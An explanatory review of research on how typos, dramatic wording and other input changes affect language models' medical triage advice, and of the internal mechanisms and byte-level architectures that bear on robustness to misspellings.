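The typos are random letters inserted or substituted at 3% of positions, which damages about one word in seven. In one message, "the past few days" became "the pastV feWw days". This is more damage than normal, since *Ensuring Safety and Trust* reports spelling error rates of up to 7% in patient notes. The typos also don't reflect which keys are close together on a keyboard, and models usually perform worse on such typos than on realistic ones.

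Each model wrote at least three replies to each message. Llama 3 8B then extracted three yes-or-no answers from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive further resources such as a laboratory test.

### Typos and dramatic wording have different effects

A model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, because it picks its words partly at random. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore subtracted the changes that occur anyway:

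$$\text{extra changes} = P(\text{change} \mid \text{altered message}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{same message again})$$

The table gives the results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages. The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in either direction | Extra changes towards self-care | Extra wrong changes towards self-care |
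|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Typos made the advice less stable but hardly pushed it towards self-care, so most of the extra changes must have been towards more care. Dramatic wording clearly pushed it further towards self-care, the harmful direction. The difference between typos and extra spaces is less certain, because each has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. On the question about visiting a clinician, models dropped a recommended visit 1.9 points more often with typos than with repetition, compared with 4.0 points for extra spaces and 3.8 for dramatic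 wording.

The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* merged these effects, reporting a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine changes. In the paper, that range describes changed answers in either direction. The increase in self-care advice ranged from 1.0 points for typos to 6.5 for dramatic wording.

The effect of dramatic wording may also come partly from the rewriting itself. Llama 3 8B made the cancer cases about 15% longer when it added this wording, while the typos barely changed their length.

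### Differences between women and men

For most of the altered messages, the models stopped recommending a visit more often for women than for men, and were more often wrong to do so. Their self-care advice changed more often for men in several test conditions, but they wrongly told more women to manage at home. When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. MIT News reported the 7% figure without mentioning the extra spaces.

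Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all signs of gender and grouped the patients by the gender that each model guessed. But the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so these groups are weak evidence about real women and men. The groups may partly reflect how serious the cases were. GPT-4 never advised urgent action for the cancer patients it guessed were women.

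### Clinicians and models on the same cases

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave altered cases to both language models and clinicians in *The MedPerturb Dataset* to see whether clinicians also react to such changes. The "clinicians" were 36 medical students in the United States. The researchers produced 800 texts from 200 cases. They changed the patient's gender or the wording in 100 cases from the same two sources as before, and turned another 100, from medical exams and dermatology, into conversations and summaries. They did not test typos or extra spaces.

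Three students read each text and answered the same three yes-or-no questions, for a total of 7,200 answers. No student saw two versions of the same case. Four models, largely the same as before, gave 28,800 answers.

The students recommended self-care more often than the models, by about 37 percentage points on average. The models almost never recommended it and almost always recommended tests or other resources. This makes the danger described in *The Medium is the Message* seem smaller, since a model that hardly ever advises self-care can hardly ever do so wrongly. The results of the two tests may differ partly because the models wrote free replies in the earlier one and answered yes or no in this one. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such choices of format affect how often models seem to fail at triage, the sorting of patients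 by urgency.

Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and wording affect models more than clinicians. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text, $a$, predicts the answer to the altered one, $b$:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The students scored higher on nearly every comparison, which the researchers took to mean that their decisions were more stable. But the measure, mutual information, gives a low score to anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose students recommend self-care in 50 of 100 cases, and an alteration changes 10 answers in each direction. They score 0.19. A model that advises against self-care in all 100 cases scores 0, even though the alteration changes none of its answers. The models' answers were close to this extreme, so their low scores are weak evidence that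 the wording changed their decisions.

Other figures suggest that dramatic wording strongly affected the students. The table shows how often the majority of students and the majority of models agreed.

| Messages | Self-care | Visit | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, original | 38% | 82% | 68% |
| Cancer, uncertain wording | 54% | 90% | 66% |
| Cancer, dramatic wording | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Reddit, original | 54% | 70% | 52% |
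| Reddit, uncertain wording | 62% | 74% | 58% |
| Reddit, dramatic wording | 84% | 92% | 84% |

The researchers attribute the rise in agreement mainly to less self-care advice and more requests for resources. Since the models hardly ever advised self-care, most of that change must have come from the students. On the cancer cases, a majority of the students apparently favoured self-care for about 60% of the original messages but for fewer than 10% of the dramatic ones. Dramatic wording therefore seems to have made the students more cautious, while it made the models in the earlier study more likely to advise self-care.

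The students also changed their decisions when they read summaries written by GPT-4 instead of the original cases. Their recommendations for self-care rose by over 30% and those for resources fell by about 20%, while the models' recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms.

Each version of a case went to different students, so some of the changes in their answers reflect differences between readers. Agreement between students on the same text was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 is perfect. At 0.3, with half of the answers "yes", two students would disagree about 35% of the time even if they read the same text.

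MIT News also reported that the same changes do not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, citing follow-up work that was then under review. If that work was MedPerturb, it does not support the claim. MedPerturb did not test typos, and it had no fixed correct answers against which to measure accuracy.

### Imperfect input in other medical tasks

Typos moderately reduced model performance in Joshi, Mehta and colleagues' *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026). They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT, on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, classifying medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes. They added typos, replaced words with homophones, or deleted words, each at three strengths.

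Of 270 results, 151 improved or fell by less than 5%, and 15 fell by more than half. Many of these results are different scores for the same test, so they are not independent.

| Error | Improved | Fell by under 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The effects of typos and homophones did not differ significantly. Deleting words was worse, as one would expect, because a reader can often recover "diabetes" from "diabtes" but not when the word is missing.

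Some improvements reflect the labels in the answer key more than the models' ability. The key classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease, but a model labelled it as a tumour. When the noise damaged "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the key's label. Both labels describe gallbladder cancer, so the model scored better only because it had lost relevant information.

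These results agree with *The Medium is the Message* that typos usually do limited damage. They cannot confirm or contradict its findings about self-care, because none of the tasks involved advising a patient. Joshi and colleagues also count any fall of less than 5% as stable, and many of the shifts towards self-care were smaller than that.

### Does changed advice mean harm?

*The Medium is the Message* used the advice in highly rated replies from clinicians to decide which changes were wrong. These replies were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The patients' outcomes are unknown. Another clinician would probably have given different advice in a fair number of cases, given how often the medical students disagreed.

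Wrong self-care advice became more common on these messages, but overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have become rarer. Counting only the wrong self-care advice therefore overstates the damage, though the change could still harm patients if a missed illness is worse than an unnecessary visit.

The study has firmer evidence from 1,333 exam-style cases with known diagnoses. Typos lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the models read a case, a conversation or a summary. The other changes, including exclamation marks (5.2 to 7.6 points) and capitals (6.9 to 8.0), lowered it by similar amounts, so misspelled words don't seem to be a special problem here.

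It is also unclear how much the advice varies without any typos. *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, a 2024 study, gave ChatGPT the same kidney patients' messages in repeated trials and reported near-perfect overall agreement. Gourabathina and colleagues reran their test at a temperature of 0, which should remove the random choice of words, and reported that 24% of recommendations changed on average. But their table also lists 24% for the unaltered messages, and 24.8% for typos on the self-care question. Either the figure for unaltered messages is a mistake or typos had almost no effect in this test. Dramatic wording, which had the largest effect in the main test, ranked fourth in this one, at 25.5%.

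### Can writing style be evidence?

These experiments count any response to style as an error, but style can carry information about a patient. The MedPerturb prompts used words that earlier research had linked to patient anxiety. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" is less sure of the symptom than one who writes "I've developed a rash", so uncertain wording slightly changes the medical content.

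Whether a style is evidence depends on how common it is among patients who need care and among those who don't. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain complaint need a visit, and that 20% of them write dramatically, compared with 30% of the others (invented numbers). The odds that a dramatic writer needs a visit are then

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.20}{0.30} = \frac{1}{6}$$

which is a probability of about 14%. A doctor could reasonably take that into account, but a fall from 20% to 14% would seldom justify telling the patient to stay at home.

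None of the studies measured these frequencies in real messages. The researchers added the wording themselves, so it carried no information about the illness, and any model that responded to it would look mistaken. With real patients, the same response might be accurate, or it might be prejudice against people who write in a certain way.

Typos are a weaker reason to recommend less care. Many people make them because they are in a hurry or writing in a second language, neither of which makes their symptoms less serious. Joshi and colleagues point out that illness, fatigue and cognitive impairment also cause errors. A suddenly garbled message from a patient who normally writes well may be a reason for more care.

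### Newer models and possible remedies

Newer models also seem more sensitive to emotional wording than to noise. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was less affected by noise than DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, but its score on the study's main index fell by 39% when the case contained emotional language. Judgements of urgency changed in only about 5% of cases in all four models.

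Recent chatbots also tend to recommend too much care rather than too little. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation in their own words, they advised too much care in 39.6% of cases and too little in 1.4%. That test did not include typos, so it doesn't show whether typos would make the chatbots less cautious.

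Gourabathina told MIT News that medical training data is usually cleaned and structured, unlike real messages. This could explain some of the sensitivity to typos, but the study did not test it, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 were also trained on large amounts of general text. Correcting the spelling and spacing first might help, but it would leave dramatic wording unchanged. Joshi and colleagues suggest combining a model's answers to several slightly altered copies of a question. A clinic could pass the message to a person when the answers conflict, much as it could when a classifier's confidence is low.

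## What a misspelled word does inside a language model

A model may answer correctly without recognising a misspelled word, by relying on the rest of the message. To check whether it recognised the word, researchers examine the vectors it computes between the input and the answer.

Suppose a tokenizer cuts "wiat" into "w" and "iat" (real tokenizers differ). The vectors for these pieces have little to do with waiting at first, but each layer changes them in two steps. Attention adds information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each vector by itself. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so a layer can add some of the meaning of "wait" to a vector that began as "iat". Most large language models, like GPT-2, use only the context to the left, so the last piece of a word is the first position where the model can combine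 information about all of the word's letters.

### Finding the whole word in its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector of a split word's last piece comes to represent the whole word. They took words that Llama 2 7B (2023), an open model from Meta, normally receives as one token, and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the vector of the last piece with every vector in the model's input table. If the closest match to the vector for "ts" was "cats", they counted the word as recovered. They then repeated the test with typos, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one.

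| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, artificial split | over 80% | 93% |
| Typo | about 40% | 66% |

Recovery peaked around layer 15 of 32 and then declined, possibly because the later layers prepare the prediction of the next token. In both rows the model receives a word in pieces, so splitting alone can't explain why recovery was so much worse for typos. The changed letters probably account for most of the gap, though typos may also split words into less helpful pieces.

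Many correctly spelled words have no token of their own, so the input table contains no vector to compare them with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word 64% of the time, so it can assemble many words that are missing from its vocabulary. For 23% of the words, it never produced the right word, whichever layer the vector came from.

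How often the intended word appears also depends on the method used to look for it. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on misspelled words in newer models, checking whether the intended word was among the ten best matches and averaging the results over all layers. Comparing vectors with the input table found the word 89% of the time in OLMo 3 7B (2025) but only 0.1% of the time in Gemma 3 12B (2025). Their own method, which runs the vector through the remaining layers while blocking access to other tokens, found it 35% of the time in OLMo and 21% in Gemma. Gemma's vectors evidently contain information about the intended word that comparison with the input table misses. The 40% for Llama 2 also comes from one model and one method, and some words that seemed unrecovered may have been present in a form the method could not detect.

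### How the pieces come together

Attention gathers the pieces of a split word in the first few layers. Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 two-token words and found that the second piece attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, then up to 90% less in later ones. In those early layers, single-token words attended much less to the token before them. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that the last piece of a scrambled word also attends to the word's other pieces from the first layer. The amount of attention hardly depended on how much context was available, so this early gathering seems to be a fixed routine.

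The feedforward networks then supply much of the whole word's representation. Their outputs began to match the word a few layers before the last piece's vector did. To test whether these outputs were necessary, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and cancelled only the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%. Cancelling the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

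They also checked whether the model needs the recovered word to answer a question, by asking for the capitals of countries.

| Country name | Feedforward outputs cancelled | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| One token | None | 95% |
| Split in two | None | 88% |
| Split in two | Random ones | 74% |
| Split in two | Those matching the country's name | 41% |

Random cancellation did some harm here, probably because the feedforward networks also store facts. The much larger drop in the last row suggests that the model relies on the reassembled name. But all these words were spelled correctly, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how a model repairs a typo.

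Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions with every letter as a separate token. Accuracy dropped sharply when they blocked attention among the letters of each word from the early layers onwards, but much less when they started blocking in later layers.

A word that a model recovers late may be of little use for its answer. Yang and colleagues removed the part of each letter's vector that pointed towards the whole word. Starting the removal in the early layers of Llama 3.2 3B (2024) did great damage, even though the model had recovered only about a quarter of the words there. Starting it later, where the model recovered most of the other words, made little difference.

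This could explain an odd result on a set of easy science questions. Llama recovered 70% of the words at its best layer but lost 35.8 points of accuracy when every letter was a separate token, while Qwen2.5 7B (2024) recovered only 54% and lost 2.3 points. The total share of words recovered is a poor guide to how well different models cope with such input.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

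A layer contains thousands of smaller parts, some of which might specialise in misspellings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* describes a search for such parts in ten models. The search covered attention heads and neurons (the individual values inside a feedforward network).

The researchers gave each model dictionary definitions and asked for the word. For "a young swan", the answer is "cygnet". They kept only definitions that the model answered correctly, and prepared three versions of each:

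- the clean text
- a version with a typo in an important word ("youneg", or "you" and "neg" as tokens)
- a version with the correct spelling but as many pieces as the typo ("y" and "oung")

The last version serves as a control, because a neuron might respond to the extra pieces rather than to the misspelling. Each neuron's score is its average activity on typos minus its activity on clean or split text, whichever is higher:

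$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.8 on split text (invented numbers). Its score is only 0.1, because it responds to almost any split word. If its average on split text were 0.3, its score would be 0.6. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons".

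The researchers then set these neurons to zero and tested the models on other definitions. They repeated the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons set to zero instead. With no neurons disabled, every model had 100% accuracy on clean text because of how the researchers had chosen the definitions.

| Model | Clean, random neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off | Typo, nothing off | Typo, random neurons off | Typo, typo neurons off |
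|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 99% | 93% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 99% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 98% | 86% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 99% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 85% |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but not only for typos. In six of the ten models, disabling them reduced accuracy more on clean text than on misspelled text. The comparison is slightly unfair because accuracy on clean text started at 100% and could only fall. Still, disabling neurons that only repaired typos would have barely affected accuracy on clean text. The researchers suggest that these neurons also help process grammar and word structure.

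The results for attention heads are harder to interpret. The researchers looked for heads whose attention became more or less spread out when the text contained a typo, and disabled the 1.5% that changed most. In Gemma 2 27B, this lowered accuracy on clean text to 69%, but disabling random heads lowered it to 35%. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling either set left accuracy at about 10%. If disabling a few random heads does this much damage, it is hard to learn from this test what particular heads do for typos.

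The researchers also acknowledge a more basic limitation: their method finds parts of the model that respond to typos, but the scores alone can't show whether a part is repairing the word or the typo has disrupted its normal work. They give examples of both from Gemma 2 9B, using a definition in which "processed" had become "pbrocessed". The typo disturbed a head in layer 2 that normally marks sentence boundaries. Another head, in layer 5, connects words with related meanings, which the researchers interpret as repair.

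The researchers compared 100 definitions that each Gemma model still got right despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. More of the typo neurons lay between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers when the answer was right. In the two larger models, more of them lay in the earliest layers when it was wrong. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers ran the experiment once and more activity in the failed cases might mean that those typos were harder.

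### Large changes and wrong answers

It seems natural to look for the cause of an error in the layers that a typo changes most. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, a paper from August, tested this assumption with six kinds of damage, including typos, spacing errors and homophones. They averaged the vectors of a whole text at each layer $L$ and measured how far the damaged version differed from the clean one:

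$$\text{change}(L) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{clean}},\, \bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{damaged}}\right)$$

The result is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction. To find the layers that cause wrong answers, the researchers used activation patching. They took questions that a model answered correctly only when the text was clean, ran the damaged version, and replaced one layer's vectors with those from the clean run. If the answer became correct, the clean vectors at that layer were enough to undo the effect of the damaged text.

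In Llama 3 8B (2024), a misspelling changed the model's vectors only slightly in the early layers and more towards the output, but replacing the damaged vectors with clean ones (patching) worked best at layer 1. An early patch gives all the later layers clean vectors to work with. After a late patch, the earlier layers' vectors are still damaged, and the model uses them again for each new token of its answer.

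In Llama 3 and Phi-3.5 (2024), a small Microsoft model, patching tended to be less successful at layers with more change, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. These were the only two of the five main models in which patching was reliable enough for this comparison. Neighbouring layers are so similar that the correlations rest on the equivalent of three to five independent observations. The explanation above also fits Phi-3.5 less well, because its vectors changed a lot at the very start and the difference then shrank.

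Comparing the two models gives simpler evidence that a large change need not be harmful. Three other kinds of typing error changed the final layer four to five times as much in Llama 3 as in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama 3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 (2019) Wikipedia text in which they had replaced either 30% of the characters with neighbouring keys or 30% of the tokens with random ones. The typos changed more of what the model wrote next (0.80 against 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1), but the random tokens raised its prediction error more, so which had the larger effect depends on how the output is measured. The two 30% rates are not equivalent, because if each letter has a 30% chance of being wrong, only about 17% of five-letter words survive intact.

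Typos also make the layers harder to compare because they change the number of tokens, so the tenth vector in the clean text and the tenth in the damaged text may belong to different words. Chan and colleagues note that their layer measurements for typos therefore mix the effects of wrong letters, new token splits and this misalignment. They left typos out of their patching tests for the same reason. Labiosa and colleagues avoided the misalignment by averaging over the whole text, but a single misspelled word hardly affects the average of a long question.

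### A repair that only seemed to work

Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with adapters, small sets of extra weights that they trained while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They placed an adapter in one block of layers at a time and tested the models on damaged arithmetic problems.

| Model | Worst block | Deepest block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −5.3 points | +0.2 | −8.6 |
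| Qwen2.5 7B | −7.8 points | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −6.4 points | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Even in the best position, an adapter hardly helped. Patching uses vectors from the clean text, which isn't available when a real user makes a typo. An adapter has to apply one learned correction to every text, including text that needs none, and the layers after it then receive altered vectors. An earlier adapter affects more layers, but the earliest blocks were not the worst positions. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the first ten layers lowered the score by only about 1 point, so the number of later layers can't be the whole explanation.

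In an earlier version of the experiment, an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained to keep the model's vectors stable, seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. But that test stopped every answer after 100 tokens. When the researchers allowed 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. An apparent gain of 11.6 points in Qwen2.5 7B likewise became a loss of 7.5 points.

The models wrote out their reasoning before giving the result, and the test scored unfinished answers as empty. An adapter that shortened answers could therefore raise the score without improving the arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose a model can solve 78 of 100 problems but runs out of space on 30 of them, so it scores 48. With the adapter, it can solve only 74 but runs out of space on just 19 of them, so it scores 55. The score rises by 7 points even though the model can solve 4 fewer problems.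 Labiosa and colleagues withdrew the claim and recommend checking any such gain on a test that leaves enough room for the answer.

### Unusual splits without misspellings

A model can also receive a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens. A human reader would see no difference, so any loss of accuracy comes from the tokens alone. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models this way on 20 benchmarks. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept.

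| Model | Random splits | Every letter separate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better with normal tokens also tolerated unusual ones better. On a test of arithmetic word problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 78.8% when every letter was a separate token. In Liu and colleagues' arithmetic test, typos lowered the same model's accuracy by 2.1 points at a rate of 10% and by 19.1 points at 70%. Per affected word, typos reduced accuracy roughly two and a half to three times as much as splitting the word into single letters did. This rough estimate compares separate studies, but it agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a typo hinders recovery more than a split does. Tokenization accounts for part of the harm from a typo, and the wrong or missing letters seem to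 account for more.

Language models hardly distinguish a misspelled word from a correctly spelled one that has been split into unusual tokens. When Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B one of each and asked which was misspelled, it was right 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But when they asked it to repeat an unusually split word and correct any typos, it gave the right word 92% of the time.

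The version of Llama without instruction tuning recognised the words almost as well, at 90.8%. But base models like this one answered letter-by-letter questions with garbled words such as "haviin", apparently continuing the misspelled style they had detected. Training on separate questions and answers largely removed this problem. A garbled reply is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognise the words in the question.

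Models acquire this tolerance even though developers normally train them with only one split for each word. Jain, Day and Can's *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through pretraining. As training went on, unusual splits and typos both shifted the vector of a prompt's last token less and less, except in the final layer, where the shift grew. Models may learn some of this tolerance from ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which receives "dictionary" as one token but "dictionaries" as "diction" and "aries", so learning how tokens are spelled helps a model relate the two words.

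Unusual splits can even improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B counted letters in words correctly 73.5% of the time when each letter was a separate token, compared with 66.5% for normal tokens. One possible reason, according to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), is that a model given a whole word as one token reconstructs its letters only in the middle and later layers. Zheng and colleagues tested sums with ten-digit numbers, grouping the digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, instead of from the left, as the tokenizer does. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training.

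## Models that read bytes instead of word pieces

Part of the harm from a typo happens in the tokenizer, before the model has computed anything. When "doctor" is misspelled as "doctro", the tokenizer of Llama 3.2 (2024) produces "do", "ct" and "ro" instead of one familiar token, as Altıntaş and colleagues show. A byte-level model reads the bytes in which computers store text, each with one of 256 values. Chinese characters usually take three bytes each, but unaccented English letters take one, so this typo only swaps the last two of six bytes. The model still has to work out which word the writer meant, but it doesn't have to recover the letters from unrelated pieces.

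The drawback is that text is longer in bytes than in tokens. "How long is the wait at the bank?" is 33 bytes but about nine tokens. A typical token covers about four bytes, so a plain byte-level model does roughly four times as much computation on a text as a token-based model of the same size. If both models are limited to the same amount of computation, the byte-level model has to be smaller. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compared models that used equal amounts of computation per byte. The token-based model had 760 million parameters and averaged 53.3% on seven tests, while the plain byte-level model had 210 million and averaged 44.1%.

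### Cutting where the next byte is hard to predict

Newer designs reduce computation by grouping the bytes and running the largest part of the model once per group. The best known is the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) developed at Meta.

1. A small byte-level model predicts each byte from the bytes before it.
2. A new group, called a patch, begins where that prediction is especially uncertain.
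3. A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector. It also uses stored vectors for short sequences of three to eight bytes, which help it recognise common letter combinations.
4. A large network processes the patch vectors, much as an ordinary language model processes tokens.
5. A small decoder turns the results back into bytes, one at a time.

The measure of uncertainty in step 2 is entropy:

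$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\,\log_2 p_i(v)$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability that byte $i$ has the value $v$. The entropy is 3 bits if eight letters are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if one letter has a probability of 90% and another has 10%. In "George R.R. Martin", "G" forms a patch by itself because both "G" and the "e" after it are hard to predict. The rest of the name is easy to predict, so it forms a single patch. Patches average about 4.5 bytes, close to the 4.4 bytes of a Llama 3 token, so the large network runs about as often as it would with tokens.

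A typo can still affect more than one unit. It changes the predictions for the bytes that follow, which can move the cuts and give the large network a different sequence of patches. This may also help, because letters after a typo are probably harder to predict, so BLT should cut the text more finely there and use more computation on it, somewhat as a reader slows down at a misspelled word.

Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, split text only at spaces. A small encoder turns the letters of each word into one vector, so a misspelled word remains a single unit for the large network unless the typo adds or removes a space. They report that their models, at sizes of up to 7 billion parameters, are significantly more robust to altered text than token-based models. However, splitting at spaces doesn't suit languages written without them.

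### BLT on damaged text

Pagnoni and colleagues compared BLT with a token-based Llama 3 model. Both models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same collection of 1 trillion tokens of text. The researchers used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, so guessing scores 25%. They damaged the passage, the endings or both, and averaged the results. The last column shows Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much text.

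| Damage | Llama 3 | BLT | BLT's lead over Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.6% | 1.5 | 80.7% |
| 10% of characters dropped | 53.8% | 58.2% | 4.4 | 57.3% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 66.6% | 9.6 | 61.5% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 10.4 | 65.0% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 4.4 | 76.5% |
| Capitals with spaces between letters | 45.6% | 57.9% | 12.3 | 61.3% |

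BLT did better than Llama 3 with every kind of damage, by 8.2 points on average. (The paper's table gives an average of 64.3% for BLT, but BLT's five scores average 65.1%. The printed figure matches Llama 3.1's, so it may be a copying error.) Only the dropped and repeated characters resemble misspellings, and BLT's lead on dropped characters is fairly small. With characters dropped, BLT kept 60% of its normal margin over the 25% expected from guessing, while Llama 3 kept 53%. Each letter had a one-in-ten chance of being dropped, which is heavy damage because it leaves only about 59% of five-letter words intact.

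Llama 3.1 nearly matched BLT. It scored less than a point lower with dropped characters and higher on spaced capitals. More training text can therefore make up for much of what a token-based model loses because of its tokenizer, at least on this test. BLT reached a similar level with far less training text, which could matter most for languages that have little text available.

Direct access to letters helped far more with questions about spelling. BLT spelled out words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Llama 3. It was much less reliable at swapping two letters in a word, succeeding 11.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Llama 3.

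### Learning where to cut

BLT relies on a separate small model to choose its patches. H-Net, the design that Hwang and colleagues introduced, learns where to cut together with everything else. A small encoder first computes a vector for every byte. The model then compares two vectors derived from neighbouring positions, $q_t$ for the current byte and $k_{t-1}$ for the one before:

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos(q_t,k_{t-1})\right)$$

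If $p_t$ is at least 0.5, a new chunk begins. For example, a cosine of 0.6 gives $p_t = 0.2$, so the current chunk continues, while a cosine of −0.4 gives $p_t = 0.7$ and starts a new one. Only the vector at the start of each chunk goes on to the large main network. The model then copies each chunk's result back to every position in that chunk, and a small decoder predicts the next byte.

A cut is all or nothing, which makes it hard to learn by small adjustments. H-Net therefore blends the result for an uncertain chunk, $r_t$, with the blended result for the chunk before it, $m_{t-1}$:

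$$m_t = p_t\,r_t + (1-p_t)\,m_{t-1}$$

With $p_t = 0.7$, the new chunk contributes 70% and the earlier text 30%, so training can gradually strengthen a useful cut or weaken a bad one. An extra term in the training objective keeps the model from cutting everywhere or hardly at all. The model learned to cut mostly at spaces without being told what a word was, and it often still cut between words when the researchers removed the spaces. In a two-stage version, the main network is itself an H-Net, which groups the chunks again.

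### Capitals or misspellings?

Hwang and colleagues tested H-Net with the same kinds of damage. The models in the next table had 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, used about the same computation per byte, and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of text, a tenth as much as BLT. None were trained on deliberately damaged text.

| Damage | Token-based | H-Net, one stage | H-Net, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
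| None | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.2% |
| Dropped characters | 30.7% | 32.7% | 34.7% |
| Repeated characters | 28.5% | 31.2% | 33.0% |
| Random capitals | 28.0% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 58.4% | 61.7% |
| Capitals with spaces | 31.6% | 30.9% | 31.1% |

Here the advantage comes mainly from letter case. Random capitals and all capitals account for about four-fifths of the two-stage model's total lead over the token-based model on damaged text. With dropped characters, it leads by 4.0 points, slightly less than its 4.2-point lead on clean text. The one-stage model is a better comparison because it is nearly level with the token-based model on clean text. It leads by 2.0 points with dropped characters and by 15.4 points with all capitals.

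Tokenizers handle capitals badly because they treat "strawberry" and "STRAWBERRY" as unrelated strings. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the capitalised word into pieces that include "RAW" and "ERRY", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. Capital and lowercase letters also have different byte values, but a byte-level model only has to learn 26 pairs of English letters, and each pair occurs in many words. A missing letter is harder to handle because the model must infer it from the rest of the word and the sentence, whether it reads bytes or word pieces.

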